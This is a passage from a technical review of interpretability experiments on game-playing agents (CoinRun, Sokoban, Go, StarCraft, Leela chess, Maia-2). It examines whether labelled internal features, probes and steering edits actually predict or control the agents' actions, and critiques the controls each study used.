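where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The integral follows F's sensitivity to each activation as all of them grow from zero to their actual size. The entries add up to the value minus F(0), so each entry is one activation's share of the value. The researchers then applied non-negative matrix factorisation to these shares, over a few thousand screens. The resulting directions were close to single channels of the network.

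The researchers wrote the labels by hand after looking at the patches of screen that produced the strongest responses. Some labels are tentative, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and one that ends in a question mark. A feature that responded strongly to coins also responded to the white square that the game draws in the corner when the character runs right at full speed. The features sometimes misfired. In one frame, the value dropped from 94% to 85%, apparently because the network mistook the character, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw.

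To test the buzzsaw label, the researchers edited the weights of the following layer. They multiplied them by the matrix

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

which removes direction v from whatever the layer receives. They did the same for a feature labelled "enemy moving left", and also ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

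| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit gave a very clean result, raising deaths by buzzsaw more than thirtyfold without increasing any other kind of failure. The researchers report no control edits along random directions, but the two edits partly serve as controls for each other, since each mainly raised its own kind of failure. The researchers had selected the features for their effect on the value, and the edit shows that the buzzsaw feature also affects the actions.

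After the enemy edit, failures from right-moving enemies rose from 12 levels to 97, far more than chance would produce, although the researchers' summary reports no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. The researchers note that enemies can turn around, which may explain the increase. The feature could also respond weakly to enemies moving right.

Removing the buzzsaw feature added 12.4 percentage points of buzzsaw failures, while making buzzsaws invisible added 31.8, so the edited agent must still have been detecting many of them. This network has no connections that skip a layer, so all the policy's information about the screen passes through the edited layer. The remaining information about buzzsaws must have been in other directions of that layer. Repeating the procedure to remove more of it got the agent to about 50% blindness, measured by failures, before its other abilities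 suffered. A level can contain several buzzsaws and a single collision ends it, so these percentages don't measure the share of buzzsaws that the agent misses.

The researchers could find such features only in an agent trained on many different levels. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that a network usually develops features people can understand only for the aspects of a game that vary enough in training. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has few kinds of object and few rules, and the interpretable features were indeed object detectors. To test the hypothesis, the researchers varied the number of training levels, training two networks at each of seven settings. Two of the researchers then separately judged what share of each network's features was interpretable.

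| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable, average | Range of the four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is strong, but the two judges often disagreed. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Across the 14 networks, they differed by 17 percentage points on average. The judges could also partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graphs, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The disagreement is a good reason to trust the failure counts more than anyone's opinion of a feature,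 since counting collisions with buzzsaws doesn't require judging whether a feature is interpretable.

### Rewriting a Sokoban agent's plan

The best evidence that labelled features control what an agent does comes from Sokoban. The probes that Bush and colleagues trained predict, for every square, how the agent will next step onto it and which way it will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". A linear probe has one weight vector for each possible answer, and the researchers used these vectors to write to the network as well as to read from it. To make the network represent answer k at a square, they added the vector w_k to the activations there:

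$$g' = g + w_k.$$

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. In 25 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by either route, and in another 25, three boxes sat next to targets and the agent could push the fourth along either route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent set off along it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so one that merely disrupted the agent's behavior would usually count as a failure.

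As a control, they repeated everything with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives success rates in per cent for edits to each of the network's three layers, averaged over five sets of probes.

| Layer | Walking route: trained probe | Walking route: random | Box route: trained probe | Box route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
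| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes outperform the random controls in every comparison, though only by about 25 points for box routes in the first layer. The random controls did surprisingly well, but their results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points for walking routes. In the third layer, they averaged 27.8% with that much spread, so at least one set of random vectors must have succeeded on more than 60% of levels. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short route can disrupt the plan there and leave only the long route. Five random sets are too few to measure such a variable baseline well.

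Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones failed because they pushed the activations outside their normal range. Editing more squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong. The edits succeeded less often without the "never" vectors, and the drop was much larger for walking routes than for box routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by ruling squares out.

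These levels are easy, and each offers a ready alternative. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes a tougher test, on hard levels from a standard collection. Its edit is the smallest one that raises the probe's reading to a target α. If p is the probe's vector and h the activations, the edited activations are

$$h' = h+\max(0,\;\alpha-h\cdot p)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}.$$

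If the reading is already above α, the activations stay the same. Otherwise they move along p until h′·p equals α. For direction probes, the researchers also set the readings for the other answers to zero. They then counted how often the agent's next action changed as intended. In the table, F1 measures how accurately the probe predicts, and the "best case" counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping a box.

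| Probe | F1 | Effect on the action, average | Effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts better than the probe for the agent's direction, but intervening with it affects the agent's behavior slightly less. Both interventions have far less effect than one might expect from the probes' F1 scores, so accurate prediction does not guarantee that a probe can be used to control the agent.

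The researchers introduced the best case because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would get a box stuck. That is a reasonable explanation for some of the failures, but the higher best-case figures are only weak evidence for it, because they are close to what three independent tries would produce. With a success rate of 49.3% per try, at least one of three tries would succeed 87% of the time. With a rate of 7.1%, at least one would succeed 20% of the time.

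Vectors for the agent's direction worked on at least 90% of the designed levels but on 7% of moves in the hard ones. The tests also differ in nearly every other way, including the exact label, the number of squares edited and what counts as success. On the hard levels, the researchers changed only the agent's or box's current square, so the rest of the board still held the old plan. They suspect that this contradiction made the network malfunction. They also found that the agent usually returned to a better plan once they stopped intervening. A success rate therefore depends on the edit and the levels as well as the concept.

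Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's own channels instead of probe directions. They had labelled the channels by hand, so they could use each label to predict which way the agent should move after the edit. They tested 10,000 moves and used the lenient best-case measure.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels (two groups) | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Box-path channels | 86.3% |
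| Agent-path channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe, for comparison | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe, for comparison | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are the least informative, because the next-action channels come just before the output. The channels' advantage over the probe is large for the agent's own path but within the margins of error for boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the advantage to the probe also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. These channels help the probe predict, but changing them doesn't move the agent. If a probe divides its weight equally between a channel that controls the action and one that doesn't, a change of length 1 along the probe's direction moves the controlling channel by only 0.71.

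These scores need a random control, which the comparison lacks. An edit that made the agent move in a random direction would hit any one target a quarter of the time, and at least one of three targets 58% of the time. The score for agent-path channels, 53.2%, is lower than that. These channels may still do what their labels say, particularly because the test included moves that push a box, and the channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing one. But the score alone can't rule out that the edits simply disrupted the agent's behavior.

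The ablation experiment has a better control. The network carries its plan from one move to the next in its memory. The researchers set the remembered values of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute those channels from the rest of its input. This keeps the activations closer to normal than holding the channels at zero would. Doing this to all 59 channels labelled as paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To check that the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

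The next-action channels are among the 37 whose ablation did little damage, although steering them controls almost every move. These results are compatible because the network recomputes its next action at each step, so erasing the old value has little effect. This ablation tests whether the agent needs a channel's old value, while steering tests whether the channel's current value affects the move.

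Some of the most persuasive experiments made the agent perform better or behave more strangely than usual. In one, researchers worked out from the network's weights that plans spread across the board one square at a time and fade with distance. They predicted that strengthening the weights that spread the plans would help on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide; it had previously failed on anything wider than 15. The improvement is persuasive because an accidental edit is unlikely to produce one, whereas almost any damage can make an agent worse. The method is brittle, though. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40-by-40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic.

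They also predicted that the agent prefers whichever route connects to the target first, even if it is longer. They started the network with two partial plans in its memory, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each two squares from completion. The agent took the longer route. When they left the longer plan three squares short and the shorter plan two squares short, it took the shorter route. This test used a single level, but the prediction was specific and could easily have failed.

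Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels, with similar weights connecting those channels. The researchers found these channels with an automatic method that agreed only moderately with their own labels on the original network (F1 of 73.7%), and they didn't repeat the steering experiments for this comparison. They also list behaviour they can't explain, such as the agent sometimes picking a different plan when its starting position moves by one square.

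### When the policy sees only the concepts

Some systems force the policy to choose its actions using only a short list of concepts. Changing these concepts nearly always affects what the agent does, because the policy has no other input.

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) sorted a trained Go network's activations for many positions on a 7-by-7 board into 64 clusters, which he calls concepts. He then trained a new policy whose only input is the number of the current cluster. For each of 500 positions, he replaced the cluster number with five others in turn, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. Pravetz concludes that the concepts "directly drive" the agent's behaviour.

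By design, the new policy gives the same answer for every position in a cluster, apart from the rule against illegal moves. Replacing one cluster number with another therefore changes the move exactly when the policy has learned different moves for the two clusters, which happened 69.4% of the time. This rate isn't evidence about the original agent, which had access to all 128 activations. The p-value (about 10⁻⁸⁵) adds nothing, since it is roughly what a test against a rate of 50% would give, and nobody had a reason to expect 50%.

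Pravetz also removed clusters one at a time by making the agent play a random legal move whenever the removed cluster came up. The full policy won all its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program. The results below cover 500 games per removal.

| Cluster | Share of positions | Win rate after removal | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| 16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 |
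| 29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| 6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 |

The most common cluster matters much less than one that occurs half as often, so ranking features by how often they fire can be misleading. But this edit changes the agent's moves rather than its features, and any good player would do worse if it played at random in critical positions, whatever its internal features. Pravetz could have controlled for this by playing random moves in a random 15.4% of positions, or at the same stages of the game as cluster 16. He also reports that removing three other clusters improved the win rate, which is impossible if it started at 100%, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.

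Winning this game isn't evidence that an agent's concepts capture any strategy, because a policy can win without using the board state. In another experiment, a faulty mapping between two agents sent all 64 clusters to a single cluster. The resulting policy chose its moves without any information about the board and won 97.2% of its games. Another agent encountered only one cluster during play and still won 98%.

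The clusters have no human names, and they change with the clustering's random starting point. Repeating the clustering three times gave groupings with an agreement of only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, so a name for cluster 16 might not fit any cluster in the next run. The same method failed on the Atari game Breakout, where the reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. The right move in Breakout depends on the ball's speed and direction, which the clusters didn't capture.

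Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) did name the learned features in *Escaping Local Views*. Their agents fight as a team in the strategy game StarCraft, and each computes its action values from 16 concept slots. Training doesn't fix what the slots mean, so the researchers named them afterwards by attribution. A decoder rebuilds the agent's observation from the slots, and they measured how strongly each part of the rebuilt observation responds to each slot. They then matched each of 11 parts, such as "enemy 1" or "teammate 2", to a different slot to maximize the total response.

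Each slot has a probability p of being "present", which blends two vectors:

$$c = p\,c^{+}(h)+(1-p)\,c^{-}(h).$$

The researchers fixed p at 0 or 1 for one slot at a time and had the team play 10 episodes with three units against five. Without this change, the team won every episode.

| Slot's assigned name | Win rate, fixed off | Win rate, fixed on |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The agent's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
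| Movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Enemy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Last action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Enemy 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unit type | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Ten episodes are enough to show clearly that some slots matter more than others, but too few to distinguish the slots in the middle of the table. Six wins out of ten is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

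The results give little support for the names. The five enemies are all the same kind of unit, yet the agents lose every game when "enemy 3" is switched off and three in ten when "enemy 5" is. Such a large difference would be odd if the slots only tracked enemies. The slots probably carry other information too, which the matching procedure hides by assigning exactly one slot to each part of the observation. A more direct test of "enemy 3" would be to switch the slot off and count how often the agents attack that enemy compared with the other four. Sun and colleagues do show that the "enemy 1" slot became less active when that enemy moved away and dropped sharply when it died, but only for one agent in one episode.

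Describing a feature as "off" when p is 0 is also misleading. Both vectors in the formula depend on h, the agent's summary of what it has seen so far, so setting p to 0 replaces one vector with another that can still carry information about the enemy. The published interventions cover only the 11 named slots, although the five unnamed ones would have been a natural control.

### How interventions mislead

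An edit can change the agent's behaviour just by producing activations that never occur in play. The strongest edits in both sets of Sokoban probe experiments had this problem, and on the hard levels they made the agent act at random. Comparing the edited activations with those from normal play helps to catch this. If a feature normally ranges from 0 to 8 and the effect appears only at 30, the effect probably comes more from disrupting the network than from the feature's role in normal play. Plotting the effect against the strength of the edit shows whether there is some effect within the feature's normal range, as there should be if the agent really uses the feature.

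Backup pathways cause the opposite mistake. Suppose an agent has two buzzsaw detectors and jumps if either is on. Removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that the agent uses neither, even though removing both stops the jump. The CoinRun agent had such backups, at least in part, and the Sokoban agent has several channels for each direction of movement. A null result from removing a single feature is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't use it. The researcher should also remove groups of features that share a label and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size, as Taufeeque and colleagues did.

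Finally, an edit can change more than the concept it targets. Feature directions are rarely perpendicular. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, strengthening one feature by 10 raises the reading along the other by 3, which may be enough to switch it on. Even an edit that changes only one feature can affect two concepts if the feature responds to both. For example, removing the CoinRun feature that responded to both coins and full speed could change the agent's jumps by removing information about its speed, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the change to the coin. Researchers can detect such side effects by reading the other labels with their own probes after the edit, as long as the network represents those labels in a form the probes can read.

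Editing the game is a good cross-check because it doesn't change the network. In CoinRun, making the buzzsaws invisible showed how far the feature edit fell short of blinding the agent to them. In Leela, taking a pawn off the board had almost the same effect as removing the pawn feature. The researcher can look for backups in the network when the feature edit has less effect than the game edit, and for side effects when it has more.

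## When a concept is present but does not decide the action

A label can pass all the earlier checks and still give the wrong prediction. This can happen when the feature fires when the label is true, and removing it changes the agent's output, but something else has more influence on which action the agent takes.

Suppose a CoinRun agent can only jump or stay, and its score for jumping is

$$s=-3+4b-2n,$$

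where b is 1 if a buzzsaw feature is on and n is 1 if a feature for an enemy on the platform above is on. The probability of a jump is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With only the buzzsaw feature on, this comes to 73%. With both on it is 27%, so an agent that takes its likelier action stays. Removing the buzzsaw feature at that moment lowers the probability to below 1%. That is a large effect in the expected direction, but the agent stays either way, and anyone who predicts a jump from the buzzsaw feature will be wrong whenever there is an enemy above.

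In such cases, researchers often distinguish encoding a concept from using it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several fields, argues that whether information is "usable" depends on what one assumes about the part of the system that reads it. A successful linear probe shows that a later layer could read the concept in the same way, but not that any layer does, or that the result outweighs everything else that reaches the output. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) sets a stricter standard for robot policies. After an edit to the represented height of a mug, the robot should act as it would if the mug had really moved. The invented agent meets even this standard, since removing its buzzsaw feature has the same effect on its actions as removing the buzzsaw itself.

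### Look-ahead in Leela

The most thoroughly studied real case is in Leela's policy network. It builds on evidence that the network represents later moves as well as the current one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, took 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play. They kept the 22,500 that Leela solves without search but a smaller, weaker network does not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is a pawn capture, and White then mates with a rook on h4. The rook move is the follow-up, the move the player makes after the opponent's reply.

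Leela has separate activations for each square, so the researchers could test whether those on h4 matter while the network is still choosing the knight move. They altered the position slightly so that Leela no longer rated the winning move highly, ran the network on the altered position, and copied the activations of one square at one layer into the run on the original, a method called activation patching. At layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move lands reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the winning move lands, the largest effect from any other square averaged only 0.55.

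They also found an attention head that often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the square of the current move. Setting that one attention weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Finally, they trained a probe to pick out the follow-up's target square y, given the square t where the current move lands:

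$$P(y)\propto\exp\bigl(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_t\bigr).$$

Here h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, and U and V are learned matrices. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only on one kind of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the attention head matters most in puzzles of this type. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect. Cruz also found that probes can decode the opponent's reply even though patching its square has no significant direct effect.

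Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so their data exclude every case where look-ahead finds the winning move but Leela plays something else.

### Reading a policy from an intermediate layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked for those cases in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025, expanded in 2026). They needed to know which move Leela would play if its computation stopped early. Each layer of Leela adds its output to a running set of activations, so the activations after any layer have the right shape for the policy head. Feeding them in early is known as the logit lens. Leela also rescales its activations after every addition, which the usual version of the method can't handle. They therefore set the outputs of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling, and read the move probabilities from the unchanged policy head. The method has no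 parameters to train. This matters because a lens trained to reproduce the final output would tend to hide the disagreements they were looking for.

These intermediate policies can play whole games. In a tournament among them, the policy read from the input was rated 351. Ratings stayed between about 990 and 1,120 from layer 5 to layer 11, reached 1,670 at the penultimate layer, and were 2,268 for the full network. The last layer therefore adds almost 600 points, so a policy read from an earlier layer does not show the network's true choice of move.

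The ranking of moves can change a great deal between layers. In one puzzle, the winning move is a queen sacrifice on b1. Its probability falls from 57% at the penultimate layer to 36.0% at the final layer, while the probability of a pawn push to b5 rises from 9% to 36.1%, making the pawn push the top-ranked move.

### The forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the network ranks the winning move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. They also required the full network to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the game reached them, to ensure it could play the rest of the line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 solved ones.

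| Measure | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of the probe for the follow-up | 79% | 90% |
| Winning move comes first at the penultimate layer | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Median probability of the winning move, penultimate layer | 26% | 47% |
| Median probability of the winning move, final layer | 16% | 80% |
| Average win probability from the value output, at the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
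| Average win probability from the value output, after the winning move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

Most of the look-ahead evidence also holds for the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that suited the test, patching the follow-up's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. Zeroing the single attention weight again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. So the network represents the right follow-up, and this raises the probability of the winning move, but the network still plays a different one.

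The researchers' claim that look-ahead "operates normally" in these puzzles goes a little too far. The probe is 11 points less accurate on them than on solved puzzles. Probes on untrained networks also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may arise only because these follow-ups are harder to guess from the board. A puzzle also counts as forgotten if the winning move ranks first in any of 15 readings, most of them from policies that play badly. A weak policy that favors captures will sometimes rank a winning capture first by luck. In 56% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move no longer ranked first by the penultimate layer.

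To test more directly whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead had a clear effect and the winning move still ranked first at the penultimate layer. When they zeroed the one attention weight, the winning move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights. Zeroing the matching weight in a second head as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, more than half the total, a simpler preference for forcing moves might have produced the intermediate solution.

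The value output favours the position after the winning move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. This is weaker evidence than it may appear that the network recognises the right move, because the position after the move is a different input, in which the win is easier to see. At the puzzle position itself, the value output gives an average win probability of only 21.6% and a loss probability of 36.3%. The policy and the value output therefore agree, and comparing them on the same position wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

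Search helps Leela find the winning move because it evaluates the positions that moves lead to. Leela played the winning move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it could evaluate 8 positions, and in 97.8% when it could evaluate 800. A prediction that fails for the network alone may therefore be right for the full program. On the same puzzles, the search used in training gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network would have learned from the right answer if these positions had come up in training.

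We can't tell from the 8,648 puzzles alone how often move predictions based on look-ahead features would be wrong, because the researchers selected puzzles where the network failed. Counting forgotten and solved puzzles together gives a rough error rate of 27% for hard puzzles, if look-ahead is equally common in both groups. The rate in ordinary play could be very different. To measure it, a researcher would need to collect positions without looking at the network's final choice, select those where the features point to a particular line, and count how often the network plays the first move of that line.

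### Is caution the cause?

Sandmann and colleagues argue that learned "safety priors", general preferences for safe moves, override the solutions. The first move of the solution is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. To see how such preferences develop, they used Stockfish 8's scores for concepts such as king safety and threats. For a concept c and the policy π at layer ℓ, they computed the average change that the policy's moves would bring about:

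$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr],$$

where s is the current position and s_m the position after move m. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the later layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and away from moves that create threats.

The researchers then tried to reverse this shift by steering. For each concept, they found the direction that most increases the final policy's Δc on average over ordinary positions. They added a multiple α of this direction to the activations on all 64 squares, scaled so that α = 1 adds a vector as long as typical activations. They chose α on a random half of 10,000 general puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this with 200 different splits. The best edit, which reduced the emphasis on limiting the opponent's threats at the penultimate layer, raised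 the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. At a fixed α of −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had solved. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the separate set. Steering along 50 random directions, with strengths chosen in the same way, helped far less.

The random control shows that disturbing the network isn't enough to produce the improvement, which matters because the edit is half as long as the activations. But it doesn't address the test's bias against cautious play. The winning move in a puzzle is so often a sacrifice or an attack that almost any edit favouring forcing moves should solve more puzzles. The edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the winning move had never come first at any layer. The published percentages imply that the general set contains about 450 forgotten puzzles, of which steering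 recovered about 280. The other 240 or so gains were in puzzles with no intermediate solution to release, so the overall improvement is weaker evidence of an override than it first appears.

The researchers tested whether their concepts were just standing in for types of move. Across 31 concepts, those that better distinguished captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. However, three of the four safety concepts recovered more puzzles than this relationship would predict, which is decent evidence that caution matters beyond the type of move. A better control would steer the network directly towards forcing moves, and a tournament would show whether the steered network's bolder play makes it weaker in ordinary games.

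Steering at layer 2 gives better evidence of an override. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set while barely changing the readings at the intermediate layers. About three quarters of the gain in the winning move's log odds appeared only in the last layer, so the edit mostly worked by reducing how much that layer suppresses the solution.

Caution is a more convincing explanation here than it was for the single missed mate in the Leela transcoder study, because thousands of positions support it. But the steering direction was derived from its effect on moves, so it may not match any feature the network has for safety, and the researchers say they can't describe precisely how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they checked, but their steering and patching results come from only one. The study does establish that a correctly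 labelled feature with a real effect on the output can point to one move while the network plays another, so predicting the move also requires knowing about the competing influences.

### Maia-2: the same board at eleven skill settings

Maia-2 is a chess transformer that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. It learned from human games rather than by reinforcement, so when it blunders at a low rating, it is doing what it was trained to do. It is useful for this question because researchers can change the skill setting while keeping the board and the weights the same.

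In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether Maia-2 loses chess knowledge at low rating settings or uses the same knowledge differently. Maia-2 has 11 of these settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They selected 1.15 million positions where the predicted move is a blunder at the lowest setting, changes to the best move at some higher setting, and never changes back. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers estimated winning chances by more than 10 percentage points.

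They fitted linear probes for 172 yes/no concepts that a program can compute from the board. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The rest cover forks, pins, open files, possible captures and the safety of the king and queen. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first of the network's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second, and it hardly varied with the skill setting. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate when tested at the lowest.

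Maia-2's architecture makes this stability less surprising. The part that first processes the board doesn't receive the rating, and each transformer block adds its results to that part's output. Information about attackers and defenders can therefore reach the probes by the same route at every rating. Fitting the probes before the first block would show how much of the 96% was there before the rating could have any influence.

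The researchers then tried two ways to recover the best move at low settings. For the first, feature steering, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on part of the second block, chose up to 20 features that best distinguished positions with a given concept, and multiplied their activations by 2 to 20. For the second, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. The table gives the percentage of held-out positions where the model picked the best move.

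| Skill setting | Original | Random features steered | Concept features steered | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The positions were selected so that Maia-2 plays the wrong move at the lowest setting and the right one at the highest, which guarantees the steep rise in the "original" column. The band below 1200 contains two settings, and the lowest always scores zero, so the 14.4% comes entirely from the other one. This figure does not measure how often Maia-2 finds good moves in general when imitating a weak player.

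Steering the concept features clearly changed the moves but left the accuracy of the probes almost the same. The comparison with random features is probably too easy to beat, though, because the edit multiplies a feature's activation and so has no effect on the many features that are off. Features chosen for a concept are much more likely to be on when the concept is present. Choosing the random features from those active in the same position would be fairer.

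### A concept can be present without being relevant

A chess position may contain five pieces with more attackers than defenders, and the best move may deal with only one of them. A probe that detects all five doesn't show that the network can identify which one matters. Maia-2 at a low setting could represent every threat on the board and still be unable to identify the one that matters. It would then lack knowledge that none of the 172 labels measures. Jiao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the concepts they measured and leave planning over several moves to future work.

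In both interventions, the researchers supplied some of this missing judgement themselves. They tested each concept only on positions where the best move addresses it, then steered the matching features or used the matching output layer. For example, if the concept is "the opponent's piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders", addressing it means capturing that piece. An output layer trained only on such positions can therefore get many of them right by favouring captures on e5.

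This shortcut would also explain why an output layer trained for one concept did worse than the original on positions for other concepts, except in the lowest band. Jiao and colleagues take this result as evidence that the retraining brings out knowledge of a specific concept, not stronger play in general. But a learned preference for captures on one square would produce the same pattern. Training the same output layers directly on the board would show how many best moves the shortcut can find.

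A retrained output layer shows what a linear map can recover from the activations, not what Maia-2 does with them. Layers trained only on activations from the highest setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so the activations must be similar enough across settings for one map to work. But the original output layer is the same at every setting and never receives the rating, so the original difference in play must come from the activations. Jiao and colleagues make this point and don't claim to have located the mechanism.

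The steering result is more useful for judging whether labelled features predict behaviour. At skill settings below the one where the prediction changes to the best move, the original model's move failed to address the relevant concept in 93.7% of cases. Strengthening the concept's features reduced this to 48.6%. The features can therefore influence the move, but at their normal strength they usually don't decide it in these positions. Reading "the queen is under attack" from Maia-2 isn't enough to conclude that the predicted move will save the queen. That would also require knowing at least the skill setting.

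### Similar gaps in other agents

Recent work on robots and language models reports the same kind of gap, though the strength of the evidence varies. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that probes could identify, with essentially perfect accuracy, which object a robot was told to handle, even though the robot's policy did not reliably choose that object. The probes read the activations for the words of the instruction, which already name the object, so their accuracy is little evidence of what information reached the part of the network that controls the arm.

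In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models navigating a 5-by-5 grid with obstacles. A linear probe predicted how good each move was, judged by the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. Depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states. The model chose the best move while the probe ranked a worse one first in less than 2%. A probe that is right about 98% of the time or more can only rarely be wrong when the model is right, so these figures mainly reflect how often the models chose badly. It is more informative that the probe still worked when the best route required a detour, because heading towards the goal gives the wrong answer there.

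Steering along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then learned other directions from how activations changed when they marked a grid cell as blocked or free. Steering along these directions influenced the choices more consistently, especially in later layers. As in Sokoban, a direction can be good for reading a concept but poor for changing the action.
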